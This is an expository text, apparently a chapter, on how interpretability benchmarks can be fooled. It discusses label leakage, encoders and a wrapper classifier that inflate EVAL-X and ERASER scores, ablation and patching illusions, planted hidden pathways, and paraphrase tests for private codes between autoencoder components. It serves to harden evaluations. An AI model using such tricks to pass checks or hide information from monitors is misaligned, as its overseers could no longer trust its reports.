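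Very short explanations are also difficult to score. Random selections keep about half of the features, so the evaluator hardly ever trains on one pixel out of 784 or ten words from a long review, and it has to extrapolate to score such explanations. Varying the share of features kept during training would be a sensible precaution.

### Choosing evidence to suit the answer

Training the scorer on random selections of features prevents it from learning an arbitrary code, but the explainer can still pick the features that favour one answer. Suppose that two diagnoses are equally common and that each of two symptoms independently points to the right one 70% of the time. A doctor who sees both symptoms can be right at most 70% of the time, because the doctor has to guess when the symptoms disagree. Suppose also that an explainer with access to the true diagnosis shows the scorer only one symptom,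 choosing one that points to that diagnosis if it can. The chosen symptom is misleading only when both symptoms are, which happens in $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of cases, so a scorer that follows it is right 91% of the time, compared with at most 70% for the doctor who sees both.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that this can happen with attribution methods whose output depends on the class they are asked to explain, including SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, three of the most popular. In their example, a patient's discharge summary suggests a 55% chance of readmission. An explanation that keeps "chest pain" from the phrase "denies chest pain" and drops "denies" could make the chance look like 80%.

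They then tested seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries, using an evaluator trained on random selections. On all three datasets, many of the methods, when explaining the true label, found subsets of features that predicted it better than the full input did.

Some of that excess could be estimation error, since an evaluator may handle short inputs better than long ones. Two control methods that never use the label help measure this error. In theory, their subsets can't beat the full input on average, so any excess they show must be error. Their subsets did beat the full input slightly on two datasets, but by less than those of the class-dependent methods. Leakage is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the excess.

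An easy repair is to give the explainer the target model's prediction instead of the true label. In the example with two symptoms, the scorer's accuracy then returns to 70%. But the explanation can still mislead a reader about individual cases. When the symptoms disagree, the true chance is 50%, but the reader sees only the symptom that supports the prediction and concludes that it is 70%.

Distribution-aware methods go further and look for features that keep the probabilities of all classes close to their values on the full input. In theory, the best method on this kind of test is distribution-aware. But in the experiments, with predicted labels, these methods did better on average on two datasets and worse on the discharge summaries. Class-dependent attributions also have legitimate uses. A chemist who wants to know what makes molecules kill bacteria can ask about that one class for every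 molecule, so the choice of class reveals nothing.

A tester who can't see what the explainer received can check for leakage by comparing the evaluator's confidence with its accuracy. In the example with the true label, the evaluator's confidence would be 70% and its accuracy 91%. If the evaluator is well calibrated on random selections but its confidence is far too low on an explainer's selections, that is a sign that the choice of features contains information about the label.

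### Two encoders that pass EVAL-X

EVAL-X has more trouble with explainers whose only access to the target model is its predicted label. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built two of these in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, and they say that explanations produced this way encode the prediction. They also inflated the scores of another benchmark, ERASER, with a wrapper that detects edited inputs.

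Their simpler encoder works on film reviews that a classifier has labelled positive or negative:

1. Count how often each token appears in positive and in negative training reviews.
2. Take the classifier's label for a new review.
3. Highlight the $k$ tokens in the review with the highest ratio of frequency under that label to frequency under the other.

The classifier itself was 92.5% accurate. The table gives EVAL-X's accuracy when it sees only the highlighted tokens, averaged over five evaluators.

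| Tokens highlighted | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) | 61.5 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 92.4 |

Jethani and colleagues said that encoding would show up as a sharp drop in accuracy, but they gave no number. Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at 10%, and the encoder passes with ten or more tokens. At ten tokens it passes only narrowly, and the standard deviation between evaluators is 5.4 points, so some individual runs would fail. With one token the encoder clearly fails.

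The other encoder uses the evaluator to choose tokens. If it has the evaluator's weights, it can search the review for a single token that makes the evaluator give the predicted label, and accuracy under EVAL-X then matches the classifier's own. To test an encoder without the weights, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and combined their votes. This version scored 80.0% with ten tokens and 91.0% with 100. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps, but an explainer with similar training data can partly get around it.

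EVAL-X measures whether the highlighted words predict the label, and a word like "superb" is evidence that a review is positive. A high score can therefore support a claim about film reviews, but it doesn't establish a claim about the classifier, because the frequency table would highlight the same words for any classifier that gave the same label. A high score under EVAL-X is evidence that an explanation contains relevant features, but only weak evidence that the target model used them.

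The frequency table makes a good null baseline for the same reason. An attribution method that scores 86% with ten tokens is 36 points better than guessing but only about two points better than the frequency table. A reader couldn't tell from the highlighted words alone which explainer chose them, since both might choose the same ten. To distinguish the explainers, a benchmark needs reviews on which the classifier departs from ordinary word frequencies, or several classifiers that give the same label for different reasons.

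### Rationales that state the answer

An explanation in words can leak the model's prediction by stating it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied this leakage in models that answer questions and explain their answers. Simulatability is how well an observer, or simulator, can predict a model's output. Their simulator was the language model T5. One of their two datasets has multiple-choice questions about common sense. In the other, the model must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither.

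A benchmark can't just throw out every explanation that gives away the answer. By Hase and colleagues' estimate, explanations written by people did so about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% of the time on the sentence pairs. They therefore sort explanations into two groups. An explanation counts as leaking ($k=1$) if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. Within each group, they measure how much the explanation improves on the question alone, then average the two groups equally:

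$$\text{LAS}_k = \text{Acc}_k(\text{input and explanation}) - \text{Acc}_k(\text{input only}), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and these raise the simulator's accuracy from 90% to 100% on their examples. The other 20 are misleading and lower its accuracy from 55% to 45% on theirs. The LAS is zero, even though overall accuracy rises from 83% to 89%.

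Something similar happened on the common-sense questions. The single-network model produced both the answer and its justification, while the other model wrote a separate explanation for each option before choosing one. The table gives results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of explanations | Simulator accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1 | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| Model that explains each option first | 88.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 |
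| Single-network model | 92.3 | −1.3 ± 4.0 |

The single-network model had the highest simulator accuracy and an LAS that is indistinguishable from zero.

But LAS doesn't fully remove the credit for stating the answer. If an explainer writes only "The answer is B", or whichever letter applies, all of its explanations land in the leaking group, where the simulator is always right. If the simulator gets 75% from the question alone, $\text{LAS}_1$ is 25 points. $\text{LAS}_0$ has no items to average, and if one explanation in a thousand didn't leak, that single item would have half the weight in the final score. A benchmark that uses LAS should report both groups separately with their sizes and include the bare answer as a baseline.

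The sorting is imperfect too. With three possible answers, a simulator that reads a useless explanation will still guess right about a third of the time, and the explanation will then count as leaking. When three of the paper's authors acted as simulators for 600 items, they could tell the answer from the explanation in 87 of the 214 cases that T5 had classed as non-leaking.

Asking people to rate explanations doesn't solve this problem. In crowdsourced ratings of 400 examples, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

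A stronger fix is to test an explanation on inputs other than the one it explains, as Pando does. "The answer is yes" doesn't help with a new case, but "yes, because oversight is low" might. The drawback is that this test measures whether an explanation generalises, so an accurate account of one unusual decision might get a low score.

### Sharing a model or texts

Hase and colleagues also found signs of leakage through shared phrasing when they compared T5 with human simulators. The human simulators were better at predicting people's answers from people's explanations, while T5 was better at predicting the answers of models built on T5 from those models' explanations. The average difference was 12.8 percentage points. Shared phrasing may not be the only cause, because T5 had a training period and the human simulators did not.

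A benchmark can measure this effect by pairing every explainer with every scorer. For example, models from two families, A and B, could each describe the same latents and then score both sets of descriptions.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Explainer B | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Matched pairs average 0.85 and mixed pairs 0.79, so sharing a family raises the score by 0.06 on average. A better explainer would raise every score in its row and a better scorer every score in its column, but neither would change this difference. In this example, each scorer also gives its highest score to the explainer from its own family, so in a benchmark with only one scorer, the choice of scorer would determine which explainer wins.

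Whether a family bonus is a fault depends on who will read the explanations. If a person will read them, the bonus isn't evidence of a good explanation. If an auditing agent built on the same model will read them, some of the bonus may be a real benefit, provided the shared phrases convey what the target model does.

Leakage also occurs when near-copies of a text appear in both the explainer's set and the test set, because a description can quote a phrase that is repeated in a test snippet. Suppose 20 of 100 activating test snippets are such copies. If the scorer correctly labels all 20 copies, 60% of the other 80, and 90% of the non-activating snippets, balanced accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.68 + 0.90) = 0.79$. Without the copies it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.60 + 0.90) = 0.75$.

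Splitting snippets at random doesn't prevent leakage, because two snippets from one document can end up on opposite sides of the split. The builder should split whole documents, then search for near-copies across the split and remove them. Reporting the score with and without the copies takes almost no extra work and shows how much the overlap raised it. Separating the data does not guard against an explainer like Hsia and colleagues' frequency table, which needs only ordinary labelled reviews and never sees the test set.

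### Identifying an activation without describing it

Natural language autoencoders train the explainer, called the verbaliser, together with the scorer, a second model that reconstructs the activation from the verbaliser's description. A natural way to score the description is to test whether the reconstruction can be used to retrieve the right activation from many candidates.

In a draft paper, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) cites earlier work by Chalnev in which descriptions retrieved the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the two models worked together, not that the descriptions were good. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, so a description that gets the topic and a few details of a conversation right can be enough, even if it is wrong about much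 else.

Denamganaï tested how much a false claim matters, using one released autoencoder and 40 conversations. The test compared the description of each activation with eight others to see which matched the activation better. When the others described different conversations, the correct description matched better in all 320 comparisons. Another language model then rewrote descriptions to make a single claim false, in one case changing "trademark" to "copyright" and leaving the other eight claims alone. The originals matched better than these altered versions in only 60.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval about 47% to 73%), where chance is 50%. In a retrieval test, the altered descriptions identified the right activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

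This is good evidence that a single false claim barely affects retrieval, at least for this autoencoder. It is weaker evidence about the descriptions themselves, because the test assumes that the verbaliser's original description is true. If the original claim was also wrong, there was no reason for it to score higher than the altered one. The result also depends on one way of comparing a reconstruction with an activation, and a better comparison might detect the changed word.

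Denamganaï also reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner that supports the same conclusion without relying on altered descriptions. They started one autoencoder from plausible descriptions and another from implausible ones. After training, their reconstructions explained 70% and 68% of the variance in the activations. A language model judged 7.6% of the claims plausible for one and 0.7% for the other. A benchmark that scored reconstruction would have given the two nearly equal scores.

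For a benchmark, the remedy is to score each description against rivals that match it in length, style and topic but differ in one claim. The builder needs independent evidence of which claim is true. If that evidence is in the conversation itself, as it was in Denamganaï's test, the benchmark also needs an input-only baseline.

### Testing the form of an explanation

A reviewer who suspects leakage can begin by predicting the label from the explanation's form alone. For a mask, this means training a classifier on the mask without the pixels, as Rong and colleagues did. For text, the reviewer can replace the content words with placeholders and keep the length, punctuation and sentence pattern. If either stripped-down version predicts the target model's output on new items much better than always choosing the most common label, the form carries information about that output.

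Even if an explanation's length reveals the model's prediction, the scorer may not be using it. Suppose explanations of positive predictions average 12 words and explanations of negative ones average 20. A reviewer can pad the short ones and trim the long ones without changing their claims, then run the scorer again. A stable score suggests that the scorer was not relying on length.

Paraphrasing tests for many possible codes at once, including ones nobody has thought of. A model from another family rewrites each explanation, a separate check confirms that the meaning is the same, and the scorer judges both versions. Suppose that, out of 400 items, the scorer gets 30 right only with the original and 10 right only with the paraphrase. Paraphrasing then lowers the score by $20/400$, or 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. That would be a clear sign that the wording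 contributed something beyond its meaning, unless the paraphrases were harder to read. Paraphrasing each explanation twice, once in plainer language and once in more complicated language, would help distinguish these two causes.

Denamganaï's autoencoder did well on a test of this kind. The typical paraphrase moved the reconstructed activation by only 2.1% of the distance to the description of a different activation, whereas shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. So the pair had developed little private vocabulary. However, 5% of the paraphrases moved it by more than 25%, and a reader couldn't tell which ones. The model that wrote the paraphrases also came from the same family as the verbaliser, so any patterns they shared from their original training could have survived the paraphrasing.

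The same idea works for highlighted pixels. Moving a selection by a pixel or two, or smoothing its edges, hardly changes which part of the picture it marks. If the scorer's accuracy drops sharply after such a change, the explainer was probably passing information to the scorer through the exact positions of the pixels.

Paraphrasing can't detect an explanation that states the answer, because a good paraphrase will state it too. It also can't detect a selective choice of evidence, since "chest pain" without "denies" is just as misleading when reworded. To check for these problems, the reviewer needs the baselines that receive only the label, which are the bare answer for explanations in words and the frequency table for highlighted text. Both take little compute. If an explainer can't beat them, its score doesn't show that its explanations contain any information about the target model beyond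 the model's prediction.

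## Checking what happens when the test edits the model's inputs or activations

Many scoring methods edit the target model's inputs or activations and measure how its output changes. They delete the words an explanation highlights, disable the components outside a circuit, or copy part of an activation from one run of the model into another. If the explanation names something the model relies on, changing it should change the output, and changing other things should not.

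Edited inputs or activations may be unlike anything the model normally processes. For example, a film review without its highlighted words can be a string of fragments. If removing the words lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, the drop alone doesn't show whether the classifier relied on those words or just handles fragments badly.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

ERASER, a benchmark for explanations that highlight text, uses two scores based on deletion. Let $f(\hat{y} \mid x)$ be the classifier's confidence in its predicted label $\hat{y}$ for a text $x$, let $e$ be the highlighted words and let $x \setminus e$ be the rest of the text. Then

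$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(\hat{y} \mid x) - f(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(\hat{y} \mid e) - f(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

Comprehensiveness is high if the classifier's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency is high if the classifier stays confident when given only those words. Hsia and colleagues define sufficiency this way, but ERASER itself uses the opposite sign, so lower is better.

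In their example, the review is "I like this movie. The acting is great." The classifier is 70% confident that the review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave 80%, sufficiency would be 0.1 and the two scores would add up to 0.4. The confidence on the original review cancels out of this sum, leaving 0.8 minus 0.4. Apart from the choice of label, the combined score therefore depends only on the classifier's confidence on the review without the highlighted words and on the highlighted words alone, and nobody would write either of those inputs.

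### A wrapper that recognises edited inputs

Hsia and colleagues exploited this with a wrapper around an ordinary classifier:

1. For each training text, they made one copy with only the highlighted words and another with only the remaining words.
2. They trained a detector to distinguish original texts from both kinds of copy and to recognise which label the copy came from.
3. When the detector reports an original text, the wrapper passes it to the classifier as usual. For highlighted words alone, it outputs a confidence of 1 in the label. For the remaining words, it outputs 0.

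The table gives the results on Movies, ERASER's film review dataset, where each method highlighted 10% of the words. The "attention" method highlights the words the model weights most when it combines information across the text.

| Highlighting | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Combined score | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
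| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The predictions and explanations for the original reviews stayed the same, but random highlighting with the wrapper reached a combined score of 0.77, against 0.37 for LIME without the wrapper. The 0.77 may be a copying error, since the random rows are identical for Movies and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. But wrapped random highlighting also beat the best unwrapped method on MultiRC, another reading test, by 0.47 to 0.11.

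Submitting a wrapper requires control over the target model, which an ordinary explainer doesn't have. A benchmark that supplies one fixed classifier and asks competitors only for highlights is therefore well protected against deliberate manipulation. The risk remains for a benchmark that accepts a model together with its explanations, and for an auditor who tests a model that its developer controls.

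The problem the wrapper exposes can also arise without cheating. Two models can give the same predictions and the same explanations on every real text and still get very different scores, because ordinary training barely constrains how a model treats fragments. A difference in comprehensiveness between two models is therefore weak evidence that one has better explanations. Comparing two explainers on one model is safer, though their scores may differ only because one leaves behind fragments that this model handles badly.

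### Retraining the model or training it on gaps

One fix is the retraining test from the previous section, which trains a new classifier on inputs without their top-ranked features. Hooker and colleagues proposed it in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Because the new classifier is trained on inputs with gaps, unfamiliarity with them no longer explains a fall in accuracy.

But the retrained model isn't the one being explained. Suppose every positive review contains both "great" and "superb", and the original classifier uses only "great". A correct explanation highlights "great", and deleting that word ruins the original classifier's prediction. But a new classifier trained without "great" can learn to use "superb" and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the correct explanation a poor score. ROAR measures how much the remaining words reveal about the label, which is useful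 for understanding the data but doesn't show which words the original classifier used. The retrained model may also learn from the positions of the gaps, which is the mask leakage that Rong and colleagues measured.

Another repair, which Hase, Xie and Bansal suggested in 2021, is to add randomly masked copies of the texts to the training data from the start. The test then uses the same model that makes the predictions, and the incomplete texts resemble its training data. This should also make a wrapper easier to detect, because a model that gave absurd answers on masked texts would do badly on part of its own training data.

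However, the tester has to train the target model this way, so the method can't evaluate an existing model without replacing it. A model trained on gaps may also learn to rely on more words than it otherwise would, since any one of them could be missing. And random gaps don't resemble every gap an explainer leaves. If training drops each word independently half the time, a given run of ten words disappears completely in only about 0.1% of copies, so removing a ten-word phrase that an explainer highlights would still produce an unusual input. EVAL-X leaves the target model unchanged, but its score describes a separate evaluator model rather than the target.

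### Different ways to disable the rest of a circuit

Circuit scores have the same problem with activations, because a tester has to replace the activations outside the circuit with something. Setting them to zero (*zero ablation*) erases everything they carried. Replacing them with their average over many prompts (*mean ablation*), or with their values on a different prompt (*resample ablation*), erases only what varies between prompts. For example, if every prompt calls for a person's name, the average activation still indicates that a name should come next.

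*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices of this kind. Besides the replacement value, the tester chooses how finely to divide the model, whether to edit whole components or single connections, and which token positions to edit. The tester also chooses whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to edit the circuit or everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

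Their main case is a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit in 2023, reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. They measured that preference as a logit difference, the gap between the two names' scores before the model converts its scores into probabilities. Unlike the ratio $f$ from the first section, this percentage is calculated without subtracting what the disabled model achieves.

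When Miller and colleagues edited connections instead of whole components, the score rose substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and editing every token position gave lower scores than editing only the positions outside the circuit. The combination closest to the original hypothesis, which specifies particular connections at particular positions, had a median score well above 100%. This means the circuit typically preferred the right name far more than the full model did, so it is not a close copy of the model.

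The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives $2.0/2.25$, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual prompts also varied enormously, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit and the model behave quite differently on many prompts.

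These experiments show that a given circuit's score changes, but not that two competing circuits would swap ranks. A small case with a known program comes closer to showing such a swap. Researchers compiled the model from code instead of training it, and one of its connections carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so under that test the circuit needs the connection, but resampling from another input leaves the positions unchanged, so the circuit can do without it. Earlier work had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, so three automatic discovery methods based on resampling had seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues took the circuit defined by resampling as correct and used versions of the methods that edit single connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

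There may be no correct ablation until the task the circuit is supposed to explain is specified. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the explanation of the IOI task should include how the model knows that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should take that for granted. I think this is right, but it makes the results of repeating a test under several edits harder to interpret. Results can differ because one edit is misleading or because the edits measure different things.

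### Patching one direction of an activation

Activation patching seems safer because it uses only values from real runs of the model. It runs the model on one input and replaces an activation with its value from another input. If the answer changes accordingly, the activation presumably carried the relevant information. *Subspace* patching replaces only part of the activation, often its component along one direction, and keeps the rest. Both parts come from real runs, but the model may never have produced them together.

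Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong in a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and then an output $y$:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The value $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ would affect it but is always zero in normal runs. If we run the network on 1 and patch in $h_3$ from a run on 5, the output changes from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching instead along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$, changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, so the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This patch succeeds even though neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ has any effect on the output in normal runs. The two runs differ along this direction only because $h_1$ differs, and the patch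 moves part of that difference into $h_2$.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100 means that, on average, the patch reversed the preference. One column is for the hidden activations of an MLP, a block of neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The other is for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

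| Patched part | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's output weights cancel, so it cannot affect anything by itself. Removing it should be harmless, but it cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The equivalent removal in the residual stream made little difference, though the disconnected part there is an approximation based on three attention heads known to matter for the task. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and could still find a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. The MLP result therefore fails a null baseline of the kind described earlier.

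### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, and that a direction the model uses may overlap with those. On this view, an effect that depends on the part of a direction that later weights ignore is a fact about the network's geometry.

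Wu and colleagues support this with the same small network. The direction that Makelov and colleagues call faithful, that of $h_3$ alone, also has a part that the output weights cancel. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, the patch changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

This result depends on how the vector is scaled. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and the vector left after the removal, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, is shorter. A patch along the same vector rescaled to length 1 changes the output all the way to 5, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. Rescaling doesn't improve the test, though, because the misleading direction also keeps its full effect. This network's output weights respond to only one direction, so after the removal, every vector that affects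 the output points the same way. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works. The MLP in GPT-2 doesn't have this limitation, because its output weights respond to up to 768 directions.

Their other main argument is that the MLP patch failed to find any structure, because it changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases. They say their own work routinely gets much higher figures, such as about 85% on a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is significant even if the answer stays the same. Both readings make the MLP direction a poor candidate for an explanation. The choice of measure still matters, because a benchmark that reported only the 46.7% shift in preference would make the direction look much better than one that reported the 4.2% of answers changed.

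The two groups were not entirely opposed, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Part of the remaining dispute is about what a patch is supposed to prove. A successful patch is good evidence that someone can control the answer by changing this direction, but not necessarily that the model normally uses it.

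### When part of an activation does more than the whole

In the table above, the learned direction beats the whole activation in both columns. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. If a tester splits an activation into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation

$$\text{effect of one part} + \text{effect of the rest} = \text{effect of the whole}$$

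A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the MLP, the rest would have an effect of about $-8 - 46.7 = -54.7$ per cent. In the residual stream, it would be about −17 per cent. The approximation may be rough for changes this large, but it shows why an excess alone, which Makelov and colleagues' successful case also has, doesn't prove that a direction is misleading.

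Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the way DAS trains its directions. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours directions that overshoot the effect of changing the whole input. They replaced it with an objective that aims to match that effect. Across fourteen models, this brought the learned effect in the last activation before the output from far above the target to close to it. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Much of that lead comes from the training objective, so a larger effect is not good evidence that DAS isolates the concept more cleanly. A benchmark can guard against this misreading by reporting the effect of patching the whole activation beside every learned effect, which requires no training.

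### Activations the model would not produce itself

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how far common edits move activations from their usual distribution. Patching with DAS, adding the average difference between two classes, and replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction all moved them further than samples ordinarily vary. Geometry makes this hard to avoid. Suppose a model's activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both in the circle, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives $(1,1)$, which is outside it, 1.41 from the origin.

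An edit that leaves the usual distribution is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. It is harmful if it produces the expected answer by activating a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which adding the average difference between classes A and B makes it classify both examples of B as A. For one of the two, that classification comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural example. They propose adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the intended properties. The penalty reduced the deviation without reducing accuracy, but they warn that smaller deviations don't rule out hidden pathways.

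The warning seems justified. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on all the benchmark's ordinary prompts, and switching them off shows which successful patches depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of distance from natural activations identified those patches less accurately than guessing would, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.21 to 0.46. Patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small change was enough to activate the pathway.

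Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream. They restrict later neurons to the range they show on natural inputs with the same answer and measure how much of the model's preference disappears. The area under the curve was at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. On the three larger models, it dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

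When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more detectable kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mostly on those pathways. This shows that an optimiser will use a hidden pathway if one is available, but not how often ordinary models contain one. In unmodified models, the downstream test flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard patches. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where it flagged about 30% of successes on a grammar task after DAS had been barred from the most obvious directions. The low figures are only partly reassuring, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of the false successes on planted pathways that kept every neuron within its range.

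### Repeating the score under several edits

A reviewer can score the same explanations under several edits and check whether the ranking of explainers stays the same. For example, a benchmark might use comprehensiveness to compare three attribution methods on film reviews, with random highlighting as a baseline.

| Edit | Method A | Method B | Method C | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the words | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
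| Replace them with a blank token | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Replace them with words from other reviews | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Let a language model fill the gaps | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Methods A and B both beat C under every edit, so the benchmark supports ranking them above C, but it doesn't support ranking A against B. If repeated runs differ by up to 0.03, A and B are tied with blank tokens, A wins with deletion, and B wins with the two more natural replacements. The builder should report all four rows, since an average would give B a lead of about 0.01 and hide the fact that their order depends on the edit.

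The random column roughly shows how much damage the edit does by itself. In Hsia and colleagues' results for MultiRC, unwrapped attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.28 and random highlighting 0.10, so removing arbitrary words produced over a third of attention's score. Some of that 0.10 reflects the loss of important words, because random highlighting sometimes selects them. Replacement words can also add evidence. If they all came from negative reviews, the model's confidence in a positive label would fall whatever the tester removed, so they should come equally from both classes.

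For circuits and patches, the reviewer should choose edits that fit the claim being tested. If the claim assumes that a name comes next, mean and resample ablation are both reasonable, and a disagreement between their results is a warning. Zero ablation would test a different claim, so its results should go in a separate column. The report should include the spread across prompts as well as the average. For learned directions, it should also include the result of patching the whole activation and the fraction of answers that changed.

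A stable ranking is still limited evidence. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper would pass this test if someone trained its detector on all four edits, and hidden pathways could respond to several kinds of patch. The reviewer can make the test stronger by picking at least one edit after the explainers are final, so that nobody can prepare for it.

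## Checking the answer key

A benchmark's answer key can be wrong. If it is wrong on 20 of 100 items, an explainer that is right about all 100 scores 80%, while one that matches the key, mistakes included, scores 100%. Benchmark builders take their keys from human judgement, published findings or mechanisms they planted in the model, and each source can favour the wrong explainer in a different way.

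### Words that people would highlight

A common answer key for text classifiers comes from asking people to mark the words that justify a label. Suppose a film review reads "A superb cast. 9/10." and people mark "superb cast", but the classifier relies on "9/10". An explainer that correctly highlights "9/10" would score zero, while one that highlights "superb cast" would get a perfect score.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, note that a text classifier can be accurate by relying on grammatical quirks that no annotator would think to mark, so an explanation's agreement with human annotations is evidence only that it is plausible. They also mention SmoothGrad, which its developers proposed as an improvement on an older attribution method because its maps were less noisy, although nobody had shown that a correct map should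 be smooth.

### Known biology as a key

Scientific knowledge seems to be a more reliable answer key than opinion. In genomics, for example, databases record the locations of many motifs, short DNA patterns where proteins called transcription factors often attach. A benchmark builder can train a model to predict whether a transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA, then check whether an attribution method highlights the motif.

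*Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) did this for five factors, three models and five attribution methods. For each sequence, it found the motif-length stretch with the highest total attribution and measured how much of that stretch overlapped the recorded motif. The table gives results for one of the models, Nucleotide Transformer v3.

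| Factor | Reason for choosing it | Typical overlap with the motif |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, strong motif, meant to be easy | Median above 0.5 for all methods |
| MAX | Also meant to be easy | Median about 0.2–0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short motif of about six bases | Median about 0.2–0.4, near zero for one method |
| SP1 | Binds in regions rich in the bases G and C | Close to zero |
| TBP | Binds in regions rich in A and T | Close to zero |

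The paper concludes that background composition confounds the explanations for SP1 and TBP, but the models themselves may rely on composition. The builders matched bound and unbound sequences for chromosome and length, but a model might still distinguish many of them by their share of G and C. An attribution method that highlighted the background would then be correct but would be scored as wrong against the motif key.

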